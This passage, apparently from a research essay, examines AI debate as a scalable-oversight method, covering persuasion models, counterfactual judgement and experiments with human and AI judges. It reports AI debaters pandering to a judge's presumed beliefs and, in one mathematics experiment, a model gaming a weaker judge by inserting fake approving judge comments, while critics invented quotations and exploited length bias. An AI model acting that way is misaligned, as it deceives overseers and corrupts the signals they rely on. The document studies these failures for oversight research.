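The most important result for debate comes from adding a second persuader with the opposite aim. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if the listener will consider any interpretation, the listener's prior is the only belief that survives this competition. Suppose one persuader wants the investor to invest and the other doesn't. If the first offers an interpretation that leads to a forecast of 57%, the second can reply that the record would have been exactly the same however good the entrepreneur was. No interpretation can fit the record better, because this one makes the record certain, so the forecast returns to the investor's initial 50%. The first persuader can use the same reply against any interpretation that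 leads to a forecast below 50%.

The forecasts for the sixth startup compare as follows:

| Who interprets the record for the investor | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Nobody, and the investor uses the true interpretation | 57% |
| One persuader who wants the investment | up to 99% |
| That persuader and an opponent who wants the forecast to be accurate | up to 76% |
| Two persuaders with opposite aims | 50% |

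Competition helps in this case, because two opposed persuaders leave the investor at 50%, only seven points from the correct figure, while a single adviser could move the forecast to 99%, or to about 1% if the adviser wanted to prevent the investment. If all five startups had succeeded, though, the correct forecast would be 86%, and the opposed persuaders would still leave the investor at 50%. A single adviser who wanted the investment could move the forecast to 92%, which is much closer. Competition prevents the worst errors here by stopping the investor from learning anything from the startups' record.

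This is worse than the thesis predicts. The thesis concerns evidence that cannot distinguish between the answers, like the trial's employment rates. In the entrepreneur's case, the evidence is informative, but opposing persuaders still make the listener ignore it.

The result assumes that listeners will accept any interpretation, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call unrealistic. If listeners consider only some interpretations, competition between persuaders may cancel only part of the evidence's effect. Enough data with only one reasonable interpretation will defeat any false conclusion, but additional ambiguous data gives persuaders more to interpret in their favour. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of American presidential candidates. A long political record helps both a candidate and the candidate's opponents, because each side can find something in it to use, but nobody can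 explain away the fact that a candidate is 29 and therefore too young for the office. In the woman's case, a letter from an old employer offering her job back would be hard to reinterpret. Three months of unanswered applications would be easier, since Bob could say that she was applying for the wrong jobs and had just begun to realise it.

The figure of 76% raises a problem for honest debaters. An opponent who wants an accurate forecast but insists on giving the true interpretation can't stop the persuader from reaching 99%. The true interpretation includes a lot of luck, so it doesn't make the record very probable. The opponent does much better with a false interpretation that leads to the correct forecast and fits the record 29 times as well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that climate scientists are at a similar disadvantage if they feel obliged to mention that some variation in temperature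 is noise. Training on verdicts could therefore teach even a debater with the right answer to exaggerate how well its account explains the facts.

Persuaders also gain from speaking to each listener separately. Suppose the broker has a second customer, who starts at 40% and whose own interpretation already fits the fund's returns well. The broker can persuade either customer in private, but not both with the same pitch. The pitch that works best on the second customer leaves the first at only 38%, and any pitch strong enough to persuade the first seems implausible to the second. An AI debater usually addresses one judge at a time, so it can tailor its argument fully to what it knows about that judge.

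### A listener who chooses the most hopeful story

The earlier of the two papers, *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018), treats a narrative as a causal diagram, with arrows that run from a policy through other variables to an outcome. The public fits each diagram to accurate correlations. It then adopts the combination of narrative and policy with the best predicted outcome, after subtracting a penalty for departing from the policy it would otherwise prefer.

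One example is a debate about whether to impose sanctions on a hostile country in the hope that its regime will fall. In reality, the regime falls half the time with or without sanctions. Nationalism in the country is strong only when sanctions are imposed and the regime survives.

People who oppose sanctions say that sanctions strengthen nationalism, and that nationalism keeps the regime in power. Both correlations are real, but the second one isn't causal. Supporters of sanctions treat nationalism as an outside condition that sanctions do not affect. They point out that when nationalism is weak and sanctions are in place, the regime almost always falls. In the long run, public opinion alternates between the two narratives, and the government imposes sanctions about 59% of the time. At that point the narratives give exactly opposite forecasts:

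| | Chance that the regime falls with sanctions | Chance that it falls without them |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' narrative | 35% | 71% |
| Supporters' narrative | 71% | 35% |
| Truth | 50% | 50% |

Neither narrative drives out the other. Each becomes less misleading as the policy it recommends becomes more common, which gives the other an opening.

The evidence behind each narrative refutes the other. Opponents assume that once someone knows how strong nationalism is, knowing whether there are sanctions tells them nothing more about the regime's chances, but the supporters' figures show that it does. Supporters assume that sanctions and nationalism are unrelated, but the opponents' figures show that they are related. The public in the model never checks either narrative against the other's evidence. A debate would probably do better, because each side would have a strong motive to point out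 the conflict. But Eliaz and Spiegler note that two narratives that rely on different variables might not refute each other. They also think that someone who saw both narratives refuted might conclude that every narrative is wrong and go on believing the more hopeful one.

Checking forecasts against the historical record can fail to expose a false narrative. With sanctions in place 59% of the time, the supporters' narrative implies that the regime falls 56% of the time, but the record shows 50%. The opponents' narrative implies the correct 50%, because its errors about the two policies cancel out. It is wrong only about what would happen if the government changed its policy mix. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that two opposed policies still survive when the public rejects every narrative that misdescribes the status quo, provided there are enough narratives to support either side. A judge who requires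 a story to match everything that has happened can therefore still accept a false story about what would have happened otherwise.

An experiment could in principle expose both sanctions narratives, unlike Models A and B. Eliaz and Spiegler also assume that listeners prefer hopeful stories, on the grounds that one person has almost no influence over policy and so loses nothing by believing something pleasant. This may fit voters better than judges, whose verdicts have consequences. But a judge in a debate about a counterfactual never finds out whether the verdict was right, and so faces no penalty for preferring an agreeable story. *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2026) later applied the idea to news organisations that try to keep their audiences engaged. It found that the most profitable mixture includes false narratives, which can polarise an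 audience without giving it any information.

Competition seems to help a listener most when an opponent can produce evidence with only one reasonable interpretation, or can show that a story conflicts with figures the listener already accepts. It helps much less when both stories fit the figures, as they do once Alice and Bob have agreed on the trial.

### What experts do with historical what-ifs

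Both economic models make simplifying assumptions about listeners. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how real people judge counterfactuals. A covering law is a general principle meant to explain why particular events had to happen, such as the principle that nuclear weapons deter war. Tetlock and Lebow asked professional observers of world politics about close calls, which are claims that history could easily have gone very differently.

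Experts who were strongly committed to a covering law and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject close calls that would have undone an outcome they had already explained. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) had reported the same tendency. The experts in that study rejected close calls that threatened their preferred view of the past and embraced others, such as those that let them say a failed prediction had almost come true. An expert judge's verdict on a close call may therefore mostly reflect the judge's own theory.

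The experiments also showed that these beliefs can change. When Tetlock and Lebow encouraged experts to imagine particular what-if scenarios in detail, many took the alternatives more seriously than they had expected to. But the more effort the experts put into exploring alternative histories, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many of them.

A debater could use this effect without saying anything false. Suppose a judge thinks the course prevents 4% of people from getting a job, which makes the probability of necessity 0.48 and favours Bob. Alice asks the judge to consider how the course might do this. Someone might miss an advertisement while in class, turn down an interview to avoid losing a place on the course, lose touch with a former employer, or stop applying until the course ends. If the judge finds all four plausible and assigns 2% to each, the total is 8%,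 the probability of necessity rises to 0.56, and Alice wins.

The judge has received no new evidence about how often any of these things happens. Alice may have corrected a real oversight, because people do forget possibilities that nobody has mentioned. She may also have inflated the judge's estimate simply by describing the possibilities vividly. Bob can respond with his own reasons why such conflicts are rare, which might restore the balance or might just give the judge two sets of inflated probabilities. For historical questions, Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both why the actual outcome happened and why the alternatives did not, then balancing the conflicting intuitions. Debate is well suited to presenting both questions, but the judge can't learn from it where the right balance lies.

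### Whether AI debaters follow the judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested directly whether AI models adjust their positions to a judge. They started with 300 questions that have no answer key, mostly moral dilemmas. One was about what a scientist should do after realising that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction. They put each question several times to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) and reworded it to see whether the answer stayed the same. They kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent, and treated each model's consistent answer as its belief.

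They then told each model that it had to persuade a judge, and described the judge as likely to disagree with it. One model had ranked duty above revenge when its beliefs were measured, so they told it that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilante justice. The model could choose which side to defend.

All four models often abandoned their measured beliefs and argued the side that suited the judge. They rarely did so when Carro and colleagues left out the description of the judge. The two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent, while Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would argue back. Expecting an opponent therefore doesn't reliably discourage switching, and may encourage it in some models.

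This experiment involved no debate training. The models were told to convince the judge, so they may just have been following instructions sensibly. But the experiment does show that models can infer from a short description what a judge will want to hear, and that they will argue for it. Training on verdicts would reward them for doing so whenever the description was accurate.

The descriptions were inaccurate, because the actual judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. With that judge, debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the debaters tended to favour the same moral principles as one another, and the judge may well have shared them. If so, debaters who argued for their own beliefs were usually arguing for the judge's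 beliefs too, which could also explain why they won more often.

Two other findings fit this explanation. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare individual arguments without knowing which side their author believed. It rated the arguments that models had made against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant, so the winning arguments apparently didn't win because of their quality. The judge also tended to favour the same side of a question when the debate was repeated, even with different debaters. On average it chose its more common verdict in 78% of consultancies, 86% of debates in which the debaters took turns and 85% of debates in which they wrote simultaneously. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. But some questions were easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, and on those even a judge with no prior beliefs might keep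 reaching the same verdict because one side had the better arguments.

### What happens when models train against a judge

In their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues first trained a model without an opponent, rewarding it whenever the weaker judge accepted its solution. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed, and insert comments, written as if by the judge, that the solution was correct. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

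Training the model with a critic largely prevented this. The judge's verdicts stayed about as well correlated with the right answers as they were at the start, and the model kept its accuracy. At its best it solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the model trained without a critic and 77.3% for one trained with the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between those two models.

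But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments its criticisms kept getting longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues solved this with a limit of at most 150 words. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic easily swayed it by inventing quotations and claiming that the other side had misread the question. Letting the first debater reply helped the judge, although that debater also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

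The reward also overrode the critic's instructions. One version told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training, this critic often conceded, but by the end it hardly ever did and behaved the same way as a critic told to attack. A developer who tells debaters to ignore the judge's beliefs should expect a similar result if ignoring them loses debates. The same reward can also improve behaviour. Models told to give wrong answers gradually stopped, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win.

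Rewarding debaters for winning the judge's approval can work in mathematics because the judge approves of true answers often enough, and a wrong answer always contains a mistake that a critic might find. In a debate about Models A and B, there might be no such mistake to find. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it substantially harder to distinguish sound arguments from sycophantic ones in subjective domains.

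### What an opponent can expose

The natural reply is that an opponent makes pandering risky. If Bob panders to a judge by saying that the course harms nobody, Alice can produce the table showing that inexperienced people did much worse with the course than without it. Bob loses, and over many debates the system learns not to make that claim when such a table exists. The debater arguing against the judge's prior has more reason than a single adviser to look for such evidence, at least when the developer assigns the sides.

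This reply works when pandering requires a debater to say something false or inconsistent, but not when the judge's favourite story fits everything that anyone knows. Alice could still complain that Bob is only saying what the judge wants to hear. Even if she is right, Bob's motive is not evidence about how many people the course harms, so it gives the judge no reason to move from 0.9 to 0.8. Bob could make the same complaint about her. If the complaint won debates, both sides would learn to make it whether or not it was true, as the critic in the mathematics experiment learned to object to correct solutions.

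### When matching the judge does no harm

A defender of debate might also say that there is nothing wrong with agreeing with a judge who is right. If experienced caseworkers think short courses rarely cause anyone to lose a job, a system that learns to predict their opinion has learned something useful. A group of judges may even know more than any of its members. If 101 judges each had a 60% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, and so would a system that learned to give the majority's answer.

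This defence is sound for questions where someone can check the judges' record. No such record exists for the woman's counterfactual, so each judge's chance of being right could be 60% or 40%. If it were 40%, then by the same arithmetic the majority would be wrong 98% of the time. The judges' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because people who share a profession often share its assumptions.

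Even a good prior causes trouble if people mistake it for independent evidence. Suppose a supervisor believes that the course rarely harms anyone, holds a debate before judges who think the same, and becomes more confident when their verdict agrees. The supervisor has counted one opinion twice, because the verdict reflects a belief the judges already shared. This mistake would be easier to make with a system trained on thousands of such verdicts, because its answers would come with polished arguments and no mention of the judges.

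The loss is greatest when the system knows more than the judges but can't show them why. Suppose it has read hundreds of evaluations and interviews and has good reason to think that the course harms 10% of people, while the judges expect 3%. If one interview contains clear evidence of this, the system can quote it and win. If its estimate comes from many small indications, none of them convincing in 150 words, it will keep losing until it learns to argue from the judges' figure. Kenton and colleagues found that even a critic trained with the answer key was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. They think the judge may have been stubborn or its verdicts noisy. After training, the system would give users an answer based on 3%, and users couldn't tell that it once had reason to say 10%.

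## Experiments on AI debate with judges who hold prior beliefs

Several research teams have tested AI debate on judges who already had opinions about the subject. They used questions with known answers so they could count how many judges reached the right answer, which nobody could do in the woman's case.

### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States about the pandemic and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the rest believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether home-made cloth masks are worse than surgical ones at blocking viral aerosols.

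Each judge first said whether a claim was true. In a debate session, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy session, a single GPT-4o adviser defended an answer that was right about half the time. The judge then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and these are the shares of correct answers:

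| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Accuracy rose by about seven points after debate among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate but the sceptical judges more accurate. The sceptical judges were therefore only 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

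The two groups were almost equally accurate before they heard any arguments. A judge's general view of the pandemic poorly predicted whether they would misjudge a particular claim, since someone can trust masks in general and still be wrong about cloth ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence about judges who are wrong about a single claim than about judges whose worldview is mistaken.

Practice and selection may explain part of debate's lead over consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. For the debates, Rahman and colleagues kept only the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully.

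Judges who began at least 70% confident in a wrong answer were hard to persuade. A third switched to the right answer after a debate and 42% did after consultancy, although this difference could also be due to chance.

### Where the improvement came from

The mainstream judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy entirely because they gave up fewer right answers. They corrected a mistake in just over 15% of sessions under both protocols, but they gave up a right answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and only 8.6% of debates.

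In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues found the same pattern with different people and different questions. They wrote 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Participants first said what they believed about a general question, such as whether anyone has built a supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and lost interest. Believing that no such aircraft exists makes the second statement more plausible. Each of the 507 participants judged only one topic.

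In the debate group, 92 people answered a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, 80 people questioned a single adviser instead, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. About 20% of each group switched from the wrong statement to the right one. The groups differed in how many people abandoned the right statement, which was 22.5% of the consultancy group and 4.3% of the debate group.

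This fits the first half of the thesis, that debate can expose errors. A lone adviser who is wrong half the time talks people out of true beliefs about as often as into them, while an opponent raises objections the listener would not have thought of. Carro and colleagues also found that the consultancy group's confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but its accuracy did not improve.

Debate made people more accurate, but they were still far from reliable. The 57.6% is 53 people out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started well below 50%, which gave it more room to improve.

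Splitting the group by general belief shows how much the starting point still mattered. Those whose general belief was true went from 61.7% to 70.2%, and those whose general belief was false went from 20.0% to 44.4%. The second group improved more but would still have done better by guessing. (Each half is too small for its change to be statistically significant.)

If debate had corrected the general belief, people should also have done better on other questions about the same topic. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking another 89 people about a different statement from the one debated. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after, which is not clearly better than chance.

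### AI judges with assigned beliefs

AI judges already knew most of the answers, so Carro and colleagues had to give them beliefs. They first gave the judge a general belief, true or false, and told it to respond authentically from that perspective. Before the verdict, they told the judge that it must take its belief into account and should use only that belief and the debate, setting aside its general knowledge. They also told it that it could revise the belief if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons.

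In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate moved judges towards whatever they had been told to believe. After reading the debate, but before talking to one another, judges with true beliefs went from 91.2% correct to 97.1%, and judges with false beliefs went from 10.9% to 3.9%. The gap between the two groups grew from 80 percentage points to 93, even though both had read the same arguments.

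Two judges who apply Bayes' rule with the same likelihood ratios can't update in opposite directions, so these judges must have read the same arguments differently or followed their instructions more firmly the second time. Reading them differently can be rational, since someone convinced that no supersonic aircraft has ever flown has some reason to distrust a debater who cites Concorde's first passenger service. Carro and colleagues also told each debater to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so every judge heard one side argue from the judge's own belief.

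Other models behaved differently when they judged alone:

| Judge | True belief: before | True belief: after | False belief: before | False belief: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% | 99.5% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% | 100% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 94.9% | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.5% | 20.2% |

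GPT-5.2 moved towards its assigned belief even more strongly than Claude did. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate whichever belief they were assigned, so debate can correct an AI judge's false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the largest correction, but it still chose the false statement four times out of five.

Smaller open models were less predictable. Among judges assigned a false belief, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 44.7% to 13.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 25.2% to 32.5%. The order of the arguments also strongly affected these models. With no assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second.

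It is hard to say how far these figures measure belief. Carro and colleagues told each judge to stick to a perspective but also to abandon it for good enough reasons, and they acknowledge that judges may find this conflicting. A model that kept its false belief might have weighed the arguments and found them weak, or it might just have followed the instruction to stick to its perspective. When the researchers assigned no belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance), and the other three models in the table changed little.

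An AI judge's confidence did not help identify a bad prior. In the panels, agreeing with the assigned belief raised a judge's confidence by about 10 points, while being right raised it by only 3.5. Human judges' confidence was a better guide to accuracy. Among those who had read a debate and answered the question it addressed, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. But a developer can tell whether confidence is reliable only by comparing it with known answers.

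### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also sorted their human judges into groups of three who had read debates on the same question, and counted each group's majority vote as its verdict. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the second was the highest accuracy people reached under any arrangement.

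Group composition still made a large difference, because voting can cancel out individual mistakes but not one that most members share. Groups in which most members held a true general belief reached 83.3% accuracy by simple majority, compared with 41.7% for groups in which most held a false one.

Discussing the question in small groups did not make judges more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person discussed the question with two AI models that held opposite beliefs. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

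Among the AI panels, discussion partly reversed the debate's effect. In the three-judge Claude panels, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 84.7% for judges with true beliefs and rose from 3.9% to 15.3% for judges with false beliefs. The main reason was conformity. Judges whose answer was in the minority switched 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Half of these panels had a majority with the true belief and half with the false one, so a panel that always followed the majority's belief would be right half the time. Most arrangements came close to that. Majority voting moved three-judge panels from 50.5% to 53.8%, which is not a clear gain, and adding four more judges made no reliable difference. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

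Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given these judges different demographic profiles, so it isn't clear which kind of variety mattered.

### The same facts presented differently

Verdicts can also depend on how debaters present the facts. Liu and colleagues generated debates about four short detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one debater's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, and left the opponent's unchanged. The rewritten arguments were longer, used professional-sounding jargon, contained logical fallacies, or put a favourable point early to anchor the judge. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others.

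Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so unselected rewrites would probably have a smaller effect. But training a debater on verdicts would select arguments in a similar way, by reinforcing whatever had won before.

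Of the participants who could have correctly identified which side was using such a technique, only 30% did. Those who did were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others).

Speaking order may have mattered more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second, so about three in five judges agreed with the first speaker in either case. But the order was fixed for each story. The debater accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the two stories where that debater spoke first may have been easier.

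Liu and colleagues did not study prior beliefs. They left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, because it is hard to manipulate by changing a text. Their detective stories also contained clues that pointed to the culprit, and judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. In a dispute over how many people a course harms, a judge who knew only the trial's results would have no equivalent of physical evidence. Rhetoric might then influence the judge more than it did in the detective stories, though nobody has measured this.

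### Taking silence for agreement

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 British freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4 and meant to help them check its answer.

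The list made no difference to accuracy, as participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people would have done just as well by accepting all of its answers without doing any research.

After their research, the participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One participant wrote of a wrong answer that the AI must be correct because no information had specifically disputed it.

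By Bayes' rule, failing to find a contradiction supports the AI's answer only if that failure is more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong. If a participant thinks there is a 75% chance that the AI is right, the odds are 3 to 1. If a search turns up no contradiction 95% of the time when the answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and the participant should move only from 75% to 78%. A layperson who would find nothing either way should stay at 75%.

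The training programme's trial records fit Model A and Model B equally well, so a judge who searches them for evidence against Model A will find none. A judge who already leans towards Model A learns nothing from this, but may well become more confident in that model. An opposing debater could help by pointing out that the search was bound to find nothing.

In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, Recchia and colleagues tested single arguments for each answer rather than full debates. The half who saw these arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone.

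Their work also raises a doubt about comparisons between debate and consultancy. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, the researchers assigned the single adviser its answer, so it was wrong half the time. An adviser that chooses its own answer will usually be right more often, and so will people who defer to it. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method beat a leading model that chose its own answer.

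### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made that harder comparison with AI judges. A strong model solved programming and logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In the consultancy sessions, the strong model defended its own solution. The debates added a critic, which examined the solution and could agree or object.

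The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated what the critic said as something to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at this, and the judge tended to report the critic's opinion without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers leave open whether the same happens when no program can verify the answer.

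If it does, the outlook for the woman's case depends on what the critic knows. A critic who has found an old employer's letter has something the judge doesn't know but can check. But a critic who has only the trial's averages can't tell any better than the judge how many people the course harms, and has no evidence about that for the judge to check.

### What known answers leave untested

Every claim in these experiments had a known answer supported by evidence. Journal articles settle the claim about cloth masks, and historical records settle what the United States did about supersonic flights. The experiments therefore test whether debate can overcome a mistaken prior when there is evidence against it. Debate can often change people's minds in that situation, though strong mistaken beliefs frequently survive, and AI judges vary widely.

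The experiment may even have favoured the debater who was right. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters both factual and misleading sources to quote from. The researchers found factual sources easily, but often had to search unreliable websites for ones that supported a false claim. A debater who happened to be right about Models A and B would not have this advantage.

The gains don't refute the thesis, which is about questions that evidence can't settle. The polarised Claude panels don't prove it either, because those judges kept false beliefs despite being shown evidence. The thesis doesn't predict that failure, and a perfect reasoner wouldn't show it.

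None of the debaters in these experiments had been trained on verdicts from the judges they faced, either, so the results show little about whether such training would teach debaters to match a judge's beliefs.

The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closest to testing debate on questions that evidence can't settle, because its questions had no answer key. But they didn't vary the beliefs of the model that gave the verdicts, so the experiment couldn't show how much a different prior would have changed the outcome.

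### The missing experiment

A direct test of the thesis would vary the judges' causal beliefs, hold the evidence fixed, and use questions for which the bounds are known.

Researchers have had good reason to avoid questions without answers. Carro and colleagues explain that a debate on a subjective question might shift people's beliefs without improving them, and there would be no way to tell. Known bounds partly solve this problem, because only an answer outside them is certainly a mistake. Experimenters can then measure how well debate removes these mistakes separately from its effect on the remaining differences.

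Suppose they recruit one group of judges who think that short courses cost about 2% of people a job and another group who think the figure is about 10%. All the judges read the same transcripts, written by debaters who know nothing about them, and decide whether the woman would have been unemployed without the course. The experimenters vary only how much the evidence reveals:

| Evidence in the debate | Range for the probability of necessity | What the thesis predicts |
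|---|---|---|
| Nobody with her history found work without the course | Exactly 1 | Both groups say yes |
| Among people like her, 90% found work with the course and 10% without | 0.889 to 1 | Both groups say yes |
| The trial's averages of 50% and 30% | 0.4 to 1 | Answers below 0.4 disappear, but the groups still disagree |

In the last case, consistent judges in the first group would put the probability at 0.44 and say no, and those in the second would put it at 0.6 and say yes.

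The judges should estimate both the harmed share and the probability of necessity, before and after the debate. Experimenters could then tell whether the debate had corrected an inconsistency between the two figures or changed a belief that the evidence doesn't bear on. For example, a judge who started with consistent figures of 2% and 0.44 and ended with 10% and 0.6 would have changed such a belief.

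Producing the two groups is the difficult part. Experimenters could select people by their existing opinions, as Rahman and colleagues did, but people who disagree about training courses probably differ in other ways too. They could assign beliefs at random to AI judges, but would then have to determine whether the judges held those beliefs or were only following instructions. They could not create the difference by telling one group that the classes meet in the evening, because that fact is evidence about harm.

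With about 95 judges in each group, a manageable number, experimenters would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group in which 60% say yes and one in which 40% do. They would need considerably more judges to show that a debate had left such a difference unchanged.

If the groups still differed on the trial's averages but converged on the other two questions, that would strongly support the thesis. If they converged on all three, experimenters could examine which answers they converged on, repeating the case with different debaters and swapping the speaking order. If the judges' answers followed whichever debater was more skilful or spoke first, rhetoric would be deciding the verdicts instead of the judges' priors. If the answers always settled near 0.4, the judges might just find it natural to assume that a course harms nobody. Either result would count against the claim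 that the judge's own prior decides the verdict, but neither would show that the verdicts had become more accurate. To test accuracy, the experimenters would need an invented world in which they knew who would have found work anyway.

A second stage could test how training on the judges' verdicts affects the debaters. Experimenters could train one set of debaters on verdicts from the first group of judges and another set on verdicts from the second, using the same cases and evidence. They would then ask both sets about new cases directly, with no judge. If the two sets agreed wherever the bounds settle the answer and disagreed wherever they don't, the disagreement would have come from the judges.

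## Ways to make the verdict depend less on one judge's prior

Developers can try to reduce the judges' influence before such an experiment is run. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists "idiosyncratic priors" among the reasons why human judges introduce systematic errors into AI training. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name limited counterfactual reasoning as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. The simplest remedy is to stop asking judges for a more precise answer than the evidence allows.

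### Verdicts that give a range

A judge who knows only the trial's averages can justify a range of 0.4 to 1 for the probability of necessity, but nothing narrower. A developer could therefore have the debaters argue about the range. Alice states a lowest and a highest value, and Bob wins if he shows that either is wrong.

If Alice gives a range that is too narrow or too wide, Bob can show the mistake in a way the judge can check. Suppose Alice says the probability is between 0.4 and 0.8. Bob can point to Model B, which fits the trial and gives a probability of 1, so her range is too narrow. If she says 0.2 to 1 instead, Bob can show that anything below 0.4 contradicts the trial's employment rates, so her range is too wide.

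Bob cannot rebut a range of 0.4 to 1. The judge who gives Model A a probability of 0.8 and the one who gives it 0.9 would both accept this range, although they reach opposite verdicts on the original question. A debater therefore gains nothing by guessing what the judge believes about harm. Claiming ignorance doesn't always win either, as it could when judges reward debaters for admitting that they don't know. A debater who says "anything from 0 to 1" loses because the trial's figures rule out part of that range.

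Letting judges answer "not settled" whenever they feel unsure would be simpler, but it works less well. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of people who were at least 85% confident, accuracy rose, but only 27.6% of the verdicts were left. A judge can also feel certain that short courses are harmless without having any evidence.

The judge's prior can still enter through the assumptions that the judge accepts:

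| Assumption added to the trial's averages | Range for the probability of necessity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 to 1 |
| The course harms at most 10% of people | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| The course harms at most 5% of people | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| The course harms nobody | Exactly 0.4 |

If the judge has to choose one row, Alice will argue for the first and Bob for the last, and the verdict will again depend on the judge's prior. The judge can avoid this by reporting the whole table, which is possible because everyone agrees on the four groups and the formula. But debaters have no agreed list of models for a question such as what would have happened if President Bush had rescued Lehman Brothers, so they could not calculate where the range ends.

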